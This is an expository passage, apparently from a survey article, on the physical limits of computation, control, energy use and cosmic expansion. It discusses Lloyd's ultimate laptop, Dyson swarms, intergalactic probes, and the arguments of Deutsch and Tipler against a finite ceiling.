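These numbers are engineering estimates. A better design or a newly discovered material could raise them, while only new physics could raise the Bekenstein bound. Sandberg's limit on the size of a solid computer is also an engineering estimate. A ball of diamond with a radius of more than about 9,760 kilometres, one and a half times that of the Earth, would crush the chemical bonds at its centre. But a builder who halved the average density could double the radius and quadruple the mass, so the limit applies only to that design, not to everything intelligence could do with carbon.

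### One kilogram at every limit

Lloyd applied all of these limits to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer, which he called the "ultimate laptop". Its total energy, mc², is 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules. If all of it goes into computing, the Margolus–Levitin theorem permits up to 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the energy among more processors slows each one in proportion, so the total rate stays the same.

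The Bekenstein bound would allow a one-kilogram, one-litre sphere about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Lloyd obtained a much lower limit by calculating the maximum entropy of that much energy in that volume. He assumed that the whole kilogram had turned into light, which would have a temperature T of 5.9 × 10⁸ kelvin. Light with energy E has an entropy of 4E/3T, here 2.0 × 10⁸ joules per kelvin, and dividing by k ln 2 gives 2.1 × 10³¹ bits. Including other kinds of particle would raise the figure only slightly. Each bit could flip about 10¹⁹ times per second.

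The calculation could in principle run reversibly, but the computer would still have to remove errors. At the temperature of the memory, the Landauer limit is about two million times its value at room temperature. Lloyd calculated that the computer's surface could radiate about 7 × 10⁴⁰ bits of error per second, so the computer could tolerate errors in no more than about one operation in ten billion. At that error rate, it would radiate 4 × 10²⁶ watts, as much as the Sun, and would use up the energy equivalent of its own mass in less than a nanosecond. Lloyd took this as a sign that any real machine would have to run well below the maximum speed.

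He also considered two other forms that the kilogram might take.

| Form of the kilogram | Bits | Operations per second | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter, one bit per nucleus | 10²⁵ | 10⁴⁰ | Reading and writing so many bits |
| Light in a volume of one litre | 2 × 10³¹ | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | Containing and steering it |
| Black hole | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | It evaporates after about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds |

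The black hole would have a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, and no known technology could compress a kilogram that far. It would perform about 10³² operations before it evaporated. Physicists cannot yet say whether anyone could program it or read the answer in its radiation, because they do not yet have a theory of quantum gravity.

Nobody could build the one-litre version either. Its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion at hundreds of millions of degrees, which no solid material survives. A bomb already converts some of its mass into energy, but nobody controls where each particle goes. Lloyd assumes such control, together with perfect insulation from the outside world, and says this is "certainly not possible in current practice". Today's quantum computers work at low energies and temperatures because their operators need to control them.

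His nearest real example is a collision between two heavy nuclei in a particle accelerator, which performs roughly 10⁴ operations on 10⁴ bits in about 10⁻²⁵ seconds. The experimenters choose the nuclei and their speeds but don't control what happens after that, and the collision computes only its own outcome.

Engineers should therefore not expect to approach the limit of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. The figure for a kilogram of ordinary matter, 10⁴⁰ operations per second, is more informative because it assumes only atoms at ordinary energies, although it is an estimate rather than a proven limit. It is 10²⁰ times the speed of the supercomputer El Capitan, which performs about 10²⁰ operations per second when each bit of a result counts as one operation.

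### Control requires information

To put a system such as Lloyd's kilogram into a chosen state, a controller usually has to find out what state the system is already in, a problem that energy and memory do not capture. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd worked out how much a controller can gain from this information.

They measure disorder in bits, so that a system with W equally likely states has log₂ W bits. An open-loop controller does the same thing whatever state the system is in, like a hand brake. A closed-loop controller first takes a measurement and then chooses an action. The theorem is

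ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I

Here ΔH(closed) is the disorder that a closed-loop controller removes, ΔH(open) is the most that an open-loop controller could remove, and I is the information from the measurement. Each bit of information lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of disorder.

A ball that is equally likely to be in any of eight compartments arranged in a ring has three bits of disorder. If the controller can only turn the ring by a whole number of compartments, turning it without looking leaves the ball equally likely to be anywhere, so ΔH(open) is zero. A sensor that shows which half of the ring the ball is in provides one bit of information. The controller can then turn the ring by four places if the ball is in the wrong half and leave it alone otherwise. The ball is now in one of four compartments, so two bits of disorder remain. A controller that could tilt the ring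 so that the ball rolled to the lowest compartment would need no information, but the rolling ball would release heat into its surroundings.

A controller with a faulty sensor can remove less disorder. Touchette and Lloyd consider a controller that flips a single random bit whenever its sensor reads 1, so the bit always ends up as 0 if the sensor is accurate. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, its reading carries only 0.53 bits of information, and 0.47 bits of disorder remain.

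Touchette and Lloyd give a short proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. After the measurement, the average disorder remaining from the controller's point of view is the original amount minus I. The controller then carries out one action, which can remove no more disorder than the best open-loop action would. This version also corrects a detail by taking ΔH(open) as the maximum over all possible starting conditions, which is necessary because the measurement narrows the range of states the controller faces.

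The result sharpens an older principle from cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things. In the 1950s W. Ross Ashby formulated the law of requisite variety, under which a regulator needs as much variety in its responses as there is in the disturbances it faces. With D possible disturbances and R possible responses, the number of outcomes cannot fall below D/R, provided that different disturbances always lead to different outcomes under the same response. The ring satisfies this condition, so its eight positions and two responses leave at least four outcomes, as before. Touchette and Lloyd measure how much the controller has found out, rather than counting its available responses as Ashby did. A controller with a thousand responses and a broken sensor has enough responses to satisfy Ashby's law for a thousand disturbances, but it removes no disorder from the ring.

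Chaotic systems need a constant supply of information because small errors in them keep growing. Touchette and Lloyd studied the logistic map, a simple equation in which each value determines the next:

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ (1 − xₙ)

With r at 3.7825, the values jump about irregularly, but one value, about 0.736, would repeat forever if the system landed on it exactly. Close to that value, each step multiplies any error by 1.78. The uncertainty therefore grows by log₂ 1.78, or 0.83 bits, per step, and a controller that gathers less information than this cannot hold the system there with small adjustments to r. In Touchette and Lloyd's simulation, a feedback controller ran from step 50 to step 150 and kept the values close to 0.736. The irregular jumps returned as soon as it switched off. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) extends the approach to chaotic systems with very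 many variables and uses it to reduce the drag of a turbulent flow along a wall.

The original theorem covers only one round of measurement and action. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) cites an analogous result for the physical entropy of a system under repeated feedback. But for control in general, *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) reports that adding up the information from many rounds gives a very weak bound, because the sum leaves out what earlier measurements contribute to the current action. Removing disorder is also necessary for control but not sufficient. If the sensor were always wrong, the random bit would end up as 1 every time, which is the wrong result even though no disorder is left.

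Under the theorem, removing disorder without releasing heat on the spot requires sensors and memory that can measure and store at least one bit for each bit removed. Clearing that memory later releases the heat that the measurement had saved. The theorem does not cap the total control that a civilization could achieve. For the one-litre computer, though, correcting 7 × 10⁴⁰ bits of error per second by reversible actions would mean measuring at least that many bits per second inside something as hot as a nuclear explosion.

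### Why smaller parts do not lower the floor

Since 1950 the energy of one switching event has fallen by 11.7 orders of magnitude, and Gurses attributes about five of them to miniaturization. The Landauer limit is nevertheless the same at every level of the Barrow scale, because it depends only on the reduction of two possible states to one, regardless of the object's size or mass.

Quantum mechanics adds another energy that rises as things get smaller, because a particle confined to a smaller space has more momentum. This energy is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules for an electron in an atom-sized switch, some 200 times the Landauer limit at room temperature, and 3 × 10⁻¹² joules for adding a proton or neutron to a nucleus. In most cases the confined particle stores this energy and a machine could in principle recover it, so Gurses does not include it in the minimum. The values are conventions, since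 they depend on the length and particle chosen for each level.

The levels below the atom are more useful as fuel. Burning hydrogen in oxygen releases less than a billionth of the energy contained in the mass, fusing hydrogen releases 0.7%, and evaporating black holes would release all of it. For the same mass of fuel per second, replacing combustion with complete conversion would add 0.98 to K, almost one Kardashev type.

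Humanity has more to gain from computing more efficiently than from using more energy. Bringing its logic gates down to the Landauer limit at room temperature would add 0.57 to Gurses's combined index, K + B, while reaching Type I with present gates would add 0.27. Under the chip industry's roadmap, gates in 2033 would still use about five orders of magnitude more energy per operation than the limit.

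Living cells come much closer to the Landauer limit than logic gates do. A ribosome uses about 9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules for each bit it specifies in a protein, about 32 times the limit. The comparison is not exact, since copying a template has no minimum energy of its own, but it shows that machinery made of ordinary matter can specify structure with a tiny fraction of the energy a logic gate uses. Because ribosomes exist, they are better evidence than the one-litre computer that present technology can be improved.

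### The top of the scale

A machine that radiates its heat into the present sky cannot have a B above zero, because the sky is at 2.7 kelvin. To go higher, a civilization would need to put its heat into something colder, such as a heavy black hole. Black holes get colder as they gain mass, but if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating as the standard theory predicts, one without charge or rotation cannot exceed about 4 × 10⁵² kilograms. At that mass its temperature would be about 4 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and erasing a bit with the heat going into the black hole would take 3.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules, which corresponds to a B of 2.99.

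The highest power on the scale is c⁵/4G, or 9.1 × 10⁵¹ watts, where G is the gravitational constant. This corresponds to a K of 4.60. Together the two values give 7.58 before rounding, which is the position of what Gurses calls the "ultimate technology". It would perform 2.5 × 10¹⁰⁴ operations per second, 76 orders of magnitude more than humanity could if it used all its power to run logic gates.

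No system could reach this point. A black hole close to its largest mass can absorb almost no more disorder, and a civilization using that much power would exhaust all the energy within its reach in about 13 billion years.

The power limit is also a conjecture, based on the physicist Gary Gibbons's proposal that under general relativity, no force can exceed c⁴/4G. Gurses cites Jowsey and Visser, who proposed counterexamples, and simulations by Cardoso and colleagues, in which the power reached four fifths of the supposed maximum. With unusual starting conditions, the simulated power had no upper limit. The cold end of the scale also depends on the kind of black hole chosen. Black holes with charge or rotation can be colder than the kind Gurses uses, down to absolute zero in the extreme case.

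The value of 7.58 is therefore the corner of a chart that Gurses drew under stated assumptions, and it would change if the conjecture failed. The entropy increase of k ln 2 for each random bit is much more secure, since it requires only the second law and a count of states. New physics could provide more energy or a colder place to put heat, and so let a civilization perform more operations, but it could not remove that increase unless the second law failed.

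## How much matter and energy can be reached

How much matter and energy a civilization could acquire depends on where it lives and how far it can travel. On a planet, waste heat limits the power it can use. Around a star, the limits are the star's light and mass. Beyond the star, the limits are distance and the expansion of the universe, which leaves about 20 billion galaxies within reach.

### Waste heat on a planet

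A planet loses the waste heat of its civilization by radiating it into space, and it radiates faster only if it becomes warmer. *Waste Heat and Habitability* calculates the warming by setting the energy that the surface gains equal to the energy that it loses:

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

Here S is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre), A is the share that the planet reflects (0.3 for the Earth), Q is the waste heat per square metre and T is the surface temperature. The constant σ relates temperature to radiation, and τ accounts for the heat that the atmosphere traps. Dividing by 4 spreads the sunlight over the whole globe, including the night side. The Earth therefore absorbs 238 watts per square metre, and its average temperature T₀ is 288 kelvin. Dividing the equation by the same equation without waste heat removes τ and σ:

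T/T₀ = (1 + Q/238)^(1/4)

Humanity's waste heat now averages 0.04 watts per square metre, far less than the 2.7 watts that its greenhouse gases add. A rapid warming of 6 degrees might cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity, according to ecological models that the paper cites. By the formula, that much warming would take about 20 watts of waste heat per square metre, or 1.0 × 10¹⁶ watts in total, which is almost exactly Type I. The Earth could begin to lose its water with 42 degrees of warming, which would take 172 watts per square metre, or 8.8 × 10¹⁶ watts in total (K = 1.09). If humanity's power use grew by 2% a year, it would reach the lower total in about 320 years and the higher one in about 430.

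More efficient machines would only delay the problem. If a civilization cut its waste heat to a tenth, growth of 2% a year would cancel the gain in 116 years.

The paper itself gives a lower ceiling, a K of about 0.85 to 0.9, for planets that start at the cold outer edge of the zone where water stays liquid. This appears to be a mistake. A K of 0.9 is 10¹⁵ watts, or about 2 watts per square metre on an Earth-sized planet. By the paper's own equation, this would warm the Earth by only 0.6 degrees. The equation supports a ceiling close to Type I or slightly above it.

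Solar power heats a planet less than nuclear or fossil power does, because most of the light a panel absorbs would have warmed the ground anyway. Only the light the ground would have reflected adds heat. With perfectly black panels, this extra heat is 30% of the power collected, so a civilization could use about three times as much power for the same warming. But the Earth intercepts only 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, so without collectors or mirrors in space, K could not exceed 1.12. Capturing all of that light would warm the surface by about 27 degrees. Wind, tidal and hydroelectric power may add no direct heat, but it is unclear whether they could meet exponentially growing demand.

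A civilization could also cool its planet with sunshades or reflective particles, or move it to a wider orbit. But even in complete darkness, the Earth could release only 238 watts per square metre at its present temperature and with its present atmosphere, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts in total (a K of 1.11). To use more power without overheating the planet, a civilization would have to move its industry into space or onto lifeless worlds.

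### The light and mass of a star

A ring or shell of solar collectors orbiting a star is usually called a Dyson swarm, after the physicist Freeman Dyson. It can gather far more light than a planet and has far more surface from which to release heat. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how a civilization could build one by dismantling Mercury. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as its orbit, would provide 3.9 kilograms of material per square metre, and a thin reflecting film would need much less.

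The builders would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. They would use the power to mine the planet and launch the material into orbit, where they would turn it into more collectors to beam back power for further mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the collectors are one third efficient, that a tenth of the power goes into launching material, and that it takes five years to turn rock into a working collector. Under these assumptions, the whole planet would be gone in 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four. The result depends mainly on machines being able to build more machines without human labour. If they could, less favourable values for the other assumptions would add a few more rounds of doubling but not prevent the project.

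The Sun's output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts would then limit the swarm's power, but not everything a civilization could do with the Sun. Corbet cites a 2025 proposal by Haqq-Misra and colleagues that a star's luminosity and mass both limit a civilization without very advanced technology. Luminosity limits a civilization that only collects starlight, while mass limits one that, in Gurses's description of their work, harvests the star itself.

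These limits are far apart. Over ten billion years, the Sun radiates about 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ joules, which is less than 0.1% of the energy equivalent of its mass. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) notes that matter spiralling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light. If engineers could feed a star's worth of matter into a black hole in a controlled way, they would obtain about 80 times as much energy as the Sun will ever radiate, enough to supply a thousand times the Sun's present power for roughly 850 million years. Nobody knows how to do this, but it shows that a star's luminosity limits only the energy a civilization could obtain by collecting its light. The star's mass limits the total.

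### Why exponential growth has to end

A civilization whose power use kept growing at a steady percentage would soon need a star's entire output. At 2.3% a year, power use grows tenfold in ln 10 / ln 1.023 ≈ 101 years. Humanity now uses 1.9 × 10¹³ watts. The Sun's output is 13.3 factors of ten higher, and the Galaxy's output of 4 × 10³⁷ watts is 24.3 factors of ten higher. At that growth rate, humanity would need all of the Sun's output in about 1,350 years and all of the Galaxy's in about 2,460 years.

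The Galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across. In 2,460 years, even a signal travelling at the speed of light would cover only about 0.25% of the disc's area. Growth at this rate would therefore have to stop long before all the Galaxy's stars were in use.

The same problem arises at any speed and with any growth rate. Suppose a civilization spreads in every direction at a constant speed v and that resources are evenly distributed. After a time t, it holds a sphere of radius vt, so its resources are proportional to t³. Its relative growth rate is the rate of increase divided by the total:

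3t² / t³ = 3/t

The speed cancels out, so a faster civilization has more resources but does not grow at a higher percentage rate. If it already held a region of radius r₀ when it began to expand, its growth rate would be 3v/(r₀ + vt), which is lower. After about 130 years, expansion can no longer supply growth of 2.3% a year. After a million years, it can supply only 0.0003% a year, and the next doubling takes 260,000 years. In a thin disc such as the Galaxy's, the area reached grows as the square of time, so the rate falls to 2/t. A civilization could grow faster for a while by making better use of what it already holds, but the limits on what can be done with each kilogram and joule would eventually stop that growth too.

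The physicist Tom Murphy popularized the example of 2.3% growth in his 2011 essay *Galactic-Scale Energy*. The economist Robin Hanson and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied similar reasoning to the economy as a whole. Karnofsky calculated in *This Can't Go On* (2021) that another 8,200 years of 2% annual growth would require more than one economy the size of today's for every atom in the Galaxy.

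The usual reply is that economic value can grow faster than the resources used to produce it. A better medicine or song may use no more energy than the one it replaces, and the American economy has grown since 1979 while energy use per person has fallen. Murphy answers that if value grew forever on a fixed supply of energy, energy would become so cheap that one person could buy all of it, even though everyone still depended on it. Hanson doubts that people could keep getting vastly more value from each atom.

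This dispute is partly about what value means, since nothing in physics prevents people from attaching ever larger numbers to the same goods. It has little bearing on control over matter, because even if value could increase forever, the number of atoms a civilization could arrange or bits it could set would still depend on its resources.

### The affectable universe

The expansion of the universe limits how far anything can travel. Ord calls the region that something leaving here now could reach at up to the speed of light the "affectable universe". Cosmologists had already calculated its boundary, which they call the event horizon, but they usually define it by which present events will ever become visible from the Earth.

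To see why the region is finite, imagine a map that shows every galaxy at its present distance. As space stretches, a light-year of travel covers less and less of the map. If a(t) is the size of space at time t compared with today, the farthest point on the map that light can reach is

r = c ∫ dt / a(t)

where the integral runs from now into the infinite future. In the standard model of cosmology, distances between unbound galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years. Light then covers half as much of the map in each 12-billion-year period as in the one before, so the total approaches a finite value in the same way as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on approaches 1. If this exponential expansion had already begun, r would be 17.3 billion light-years. At present, space is expanding at a slightly faster relative rate, which reduces r to 16.5 billion light-years.

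Some galaxies within that distance are receding faster than light, but light can still catch up with them because expansion carries it along too. The affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, though Ord stresses that this estimate is uncertain. That is less than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe, which has a radius of 46.4 billion light-years. Ord assumes that dark energy stays constant, so these distances could change if it varies, as recent evidence suggests it may.

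About three galaxies a year pass permanently out of reach, which is only one part in five billion of the reachable total.

| Delay before departure | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |
| 150 billion years | All but the 55 galaxies of the Local Group |

Gravity holds the Local Group together, so our descendants could always reach its galaxies. Ord concludes that waiting would be worthwhile if it even slightly improved the spacecraft's speed or chance of success. To justify a year of preparation, the speed would need to rise by only one part in five billion.

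Speed affects the number of reachable galaxies much more than the date of departure does. A spacecraft that maintained a constant fraction of the speed of light would reach that fraction of the distance light could reach, so the number of galaxies within range would be proportional to the cube of its speed. At 10% of the speed of light, about 20 million galaxies would be reachable, a thousandth of the number reachable at the speed of light.

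A civilization also could not bring together the resources of all the galaxies it could reach. A spacecraft that travelled more than 8.2 billion light-years could never return, and its signals would never reach home. At most about 2 billion galaxies lie within that distance, so no single project could draw on the other 18 billion it could reach. Settlers in those more distant galaxies might still share the goals of the civilization that sent them.

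Ord puts the total light of the stars in the affectable universe at 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. Energy use growing at 2.3% a year would reach that level in about 3,400 years, but reaching half of the galaxies would take 30 billion years even at the speed of light. The total energy of the region is far greater, at about 10⁷⁰ joules, but 69% of that is dark energy. About 98% of the matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread so thinly between the galaxies that collecting it may be impossible. Over their lifetimes, the stars will release less than 0.1% of their mass as light. Estimates of the energy a civilization could use therefore vary enormously, depending on whether it could collect only starlight or also extract energy from matter by other means.

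### Sending probes to other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg examine whether a civilization with a Dyson swarm could claim most of this region. They use exploratory engineering, which means designing machines that known physics allows but nobody can build yet. They assume that people will eventually be able to reproduce anything that occurs in nature and automate any task.

In their plan, the swarm would power launchers such as electromagnetic guns or lasers, so the probes would not need fuel to accelerate. Each probe would fly directly to a different galaxy and carry a rocket only for braking. Its payload would be a 30-gram replicator, a machine that could copy itself using local materials. After landing on an asteroid or planet, the replicator would build more machines, then another Dyson swarm, and finally probes for the other stars in its galaxy. Two or three such stages would reach almost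 every star.

The mass of each probe follows from the rocket equation for speeds near that of light:

Δv = c tanh(u ln(m₀/m₁))

Here Δv is the change in speed, m₀ is the mass before braking, m₁ is the mass that remains and u is the effective speed of the rocket's exhaust as a fraction of the speed of light. Because m₀/m₁ depends exponentially on 1/u, a fuel with a low exhaust speed requires a much heavier rocket. Stopping 30 grams from half the speed of light takes about 31 tonnes with nuclear fission but 79 grams with antimatter. Armstrong and Sandberg choose a different launch speed for each fuel and round the masses up.

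| Braking fuel | Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Mass of each probe | Galaxies reached | Time for the swarm to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The times are based on a swarm that converts a third of the Sun's light into usable power and launchers that are 50% efficient. They are for sending two probes to each galaxy with the slower designs and 40 with the fastest. The fusion design takes the longest, at six hours, which is where the paper's title comes from.

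Armstrong and Sandberg's numbers of galaxies are lower than Ord's partly because they count only bright galaxies and partly because their probes coast. Cosmic expansion gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes. A probe launched at half the speed of light would get about 4 billion light-years. If it stopped along the way to refuel and accelerate again, it could get about 8 billion, which would put about eight times as many galaxies within reach.

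**Replication.** No one has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock, let alone one that weighs 30 grams and contains its own artificial intelligence. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that an acorn weighing as little as a gram can grow into a structure that makes more acorns, and that DNA can store about 10²¹ bits per gram, so memory is unlikely to be an obstacle. But the replicator would have to work on bare rock after a journey of up to billions of years, without the soil, air, water and surrounding life that an acorn has. They take 500 tonnes as an upper bound on its mass, based on a self-replicating probe that the engineer Robert Freitas designed in 1980. Collecting enough energy to launch probes with that payload would take between 900 and 11,400 years, which is still very short compared with the journey.

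**Dust.** At 99% of the speed of light, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit the probe with the energy of an exploding grenade, and Armstrong and Sandberg assume that it could survive nothing larger. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is

R = exp(dAρ)

where d is the distance, A is the area of the probe's front and ρ is the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. For the farthest galaxies, R is about 31. If there were ten times as many dangerous grains, R would be 31 multiplied by itself ten times, or roughly 700 trillion probes for each galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that reaching anything beyond the Local Group would then become difficult.

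The calculation also assumes that the probe can fold itself down to a cross-section of one square centimetre. That may be reasonable for a five-kilogram probe, but 35 tonnes of solid uranium with the same cross-section would form a rod more than 18 kilometres long. A wider probe would hit more dust, so the slower designs would probably need shielding, which the plan leaves out.

**Braking.** The fission rocket has to use 90% of the energy in its uranium, while Armstrong and Sandberg say that current reactor designs could reach a little over 50%. At 50%, the rocket equation gives each probe a mass of about 3,500 tonnes instead of 31. The energy budget for the antimatter design includes little more than the energy contained in the fuel, so it is realistic only if factories could make antimatter with very little waste. A probe might brake without a rocket by using a magnetic sail to push against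 the gas or magnetic field of the galaxy it was approaching, but Armstrong and Sandberg do not count on this.

Poor engines would hardly matter because the plan has so much energy to spare. If the fission probes were a hundred times heavier, the swarm would need about two days to collect the energy instead of half an hour. Dust is a more serious problem and could defeat the plan, because the number of probes needed rises exponentially. Slower probes would reduce this danger but would reach fewer galaxies. Replication is also critical, since a replicator that failed to copy itself would make every launch useless.

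Armstrong and Sandberg also calculated that civilizations in about 2.6 million galaxies could have reached the Milky Way by now if they had begun launching probes at half the speed of light two billion years ago.

### The cosmic endowment

Bostrom uses the term "cosmic endowment" for the resources that humanity could eventually reach. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he estimated that probes travelling at 50% to 99% of the speed of light could reach roughly 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars. If a tenth of 10²⁰ stars had a planet that could support a billion people for a billion years, and each person lived for a century, about 10³⁵ people could live in total.

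Computers could do much more with the same starlight. At the Landauer limit at room temperature, the Sun's output could erase about 10⁴⁷ bits per second. With 10²⁰ stars, each shining for 10¹⁸ seconds, the total is about 10⁸⁵ operations. Bostrom supposed that simulating a human brain would take 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 3 × 10²⁷ for a century of life. The starlight could then support roughly 10⁵⁸ simulated lives.

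The number of lives depends on whether simulated minds are possible and how much computation they need, but the 10⁸⁵ operations follow from the number of stars, their energy and the temperature at which the computers release heat. Real computers would waste some of the energy, and many stars are dimmer than the Sun. A civilization that could also use the mass of the stars, or compute reversibly, could perform many more operations. Gurses's ceiling of 5 × 10¹²² irreversible operations is more than 37 orders of magnitude higher, mainly because it assumes that a civilization can release its heat at about 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, the lowest temperature the universe will ever reach, instead of at room temperature.

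## The view that no upper limit exists in principle

Gurses's ceiling on irreversible operations is enormous but finite. People who deny that there is an upper limit do so for different reasons. The physicist David Deutsch thinks that only the laws of physics limit what people can do. Frank Tipler, also a physicist, argued that the laws themselves lead to infinite computation. Others expect future discoveries to overturn the present limits, or hope that a civilization could make new universes once it had used up this one.

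### Anything the laws of physics allow

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that if the laws of nature do not forbid a physical transformation, it is "achievable, given the right knowledge". He reasons that if nobody could ever carry out some transformation, whatever they knew, that would be a regularity of nature. Deutsch thinks that physical laws explain every such regularity, so the laws would forbid the transformation after all. One of his examples is a simple fusion reactor. Nobody can build one yet, but physicists are confident that no law rules it out, so people lack only the knowledge to build one. Deutsch later based constructor theory, which Gurses also uses, on the same distinction between possible and impossible transformations.

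The argument would fail if some of the necessary knowledge were beyond human understanding. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane suspected that it might be, and Richard Dawkins agrees, because he sees no reason to expect human brains to understand things that played no part in their evolution. Deutsch replies that human understanding is universal, like a general-purpose computer. Such a computer can run any program if it has enough memory and time, and people can use machines to add to their own memory and speed.

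The essay *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* considers the complaint that Deutsch's claim is a tautology, since people can obviously solve a problem if they know how. The claim is stronger than that, because it denies that cost, complexity or human nature could ever be a permanent barrier. But it does not show that anyone can obtain the knowledge in time. Suppose that a transformation required a recipe 1,000 bits long, and that the only way to find it was to try one recipe after another. There are about 10³⁰¹ recipes of that length, so Gurses's 5 × 10¹²² irreversible operations would be enough to try only a tiny fraction of them, even if each trial used just one operation. Deutsch would answer that good explanations make such blind searches unnecessary, which has often been true, but nothing guarantees that it always will be.

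Deutsch's principle also does not rule out a finite total. He applies it to transformations carried out "in a given time with given resources", and he does not claim that people could travel faster than light. If Lloyd's limit on the memory of a one-kilogram computer is correct, the laws of physics forbid exceeding it. The same is true of performing more operations than the affectable universe allows. Deutsch's principle is therefore compatible with every limit that Lloyd and Gurses calculate, although he disagrees with Corbet and Gelis-Filho, who expect technology to stall near its present level.

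His further claim that knowledge can grow forever is harder to reconcile with a finite total. A memory of N bits has only 2ᴺ possible states, so a civilization that kept learning would eventually have to find more memory or erase something it knew, and erasing releases heat. Knowledge could therefore grow forever only with an endless supply of memory, and even replacing old knowledge forever would require an endless capacity to get rid of heat.

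Deutsch's tentative answer is that our descendants might harness dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, and so create knowledge forever. The science journalist John Horgan reports this suggestion in Scientific American's *Can Science Survive the Death of the Universe?* When Horgan asked whether they might also move to other universes, Deutsch said this was possible only in "exotic and highly speculative scenarios". He added that people may one day find it comical to speculate about events 100 billion years away while basic theories of cosmology still change every few decades. Such changes are as good a reason to doubt an infinite future as to doubt confident predictions of a finite one.

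### Infinite computation before a final collapse

Tipler made a much stronger claim. In a short statement for the website Edge, he wrote that the laws of physics require knowledge and wealth to increase without limit and to become "literally infinite" by the end of time. Tipler, in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), called the final state of the universe the Omega Point. His argument needs four premises:

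1. Life survives until the end of time.
2. The universe eventually stops expanding and collapses.
3. Life spreads through the whole universe and steers the collapse so that all regions stay in contact.
4. The collapse supplies enough energy to process and store an infinite amount of information.

It may seem impossible to do infinitely many things before a collapse that is a finite time away. The Margolus–Levitin theorem, which allows a system with energy E at most 4E/h changes per second, shows what this would take. Let τ be the time left before the end, and suppose that the available energy grows as C/τ, where C is a constant. Between the moments when τ₀ and τ₁ remain, the number of changes can then be as high as

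(4C/h) ln(τ₀/τ₁)

If the energy grows as 1/τ, where τ is the time remaining, life can fit in the same number of further changes each time τ shrinks to a tenth, so the total has no upper limit. Beings who judged time by their thoughts would seem to themselves to live forever. But if the energy grew only as 1/√τ, as the energy of light does in a universe that collapses evenly, the total would be finite. Tipler relies on an uneven collapse, in which space shrinks faster in some directions than in others. This would create temperature differences that could drive engines, and in simple models the energy of the distortion does grow as 1/τ.

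The third premise is necessary because, in an ordinary collapse, light would not have time to cross the universe before the end. Horizons would cut regions off from one another, and no single mind could use all the energy. In *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, Tipler states that intelligent life must therefore be present until the end, guiding the universe so that no such horizons form. He adds that almost all the computation would take place when the universe was smaller than the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres. Physicists have no established theory of what happens at that scale, so nobody can say whether anything could store information there.

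The second premise now looks false, since the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Sandberg and Manheim (2021) point out in *What is the Upper Limit of Value?* that the universe would recollapse only if empty space had sufficiently negative energy, and that observations count against this. Without a collapse, the energy for Tipler's infinite computation never becomes available. Tipler later proposed that life could cancel the acceleration by annihilating ordinary matter, but no experiment has shown such an effect.

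Tipler's argument also runs in an odd direction, from the survival of life to how the universe must end. Galantai (2003), in *Long Futures and Type IV Civilizations*, objects that no intelligent species is guaranteed to succeed. The philosopher Graham Oppy, in *Colonising the Galaxies*, finds little support for the theory apart from what Tipler calls its beauty, which seems to lie mainly in its promise to fulfil common human desires.

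Quantum mechanics and thermodynamics might not be enough to make the total number of operations finite. In the Omega Point scenario, a universe that collapses in the right way might allow infinitely many operations, so the case for a finite total also depends on what the universe as a whole is like.

### Limits that fell and limits that held

Experts have often declared something impossible shortly before somebody did it. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that nobody would ever know the chemical composition of the stars, but within about thirty years astronomers were working it out from starlight. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and nine years later a nuclear reactor was running. If these experts were wrong about what was possible, the limits that physicists calculate today might be wrong too. Philosophers call the general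 form of this argument the pessimistic meta-induction, which holds that most successful theories of the past turned out to be false, so present ones probably will as well.

Comte and Rutherford judged what people could do by the methods they knew, and no law of physics supported their conclusions. Other limits fell even though the laws behind them, such as the conservation of energy and the second law of thermodynamics, were correct. Examples are the old belief that gravity powered the Sun and von Neumann's guess about heat in computers. In 1873 the physicist Ernst Abbe showed that a light microscope cannot separate points closer together than about half a wavelength. Modern microscopes get around this by making neighbouring molecules glow at different times, and Abbe's optics remains correct for molecules that glow at the same time.

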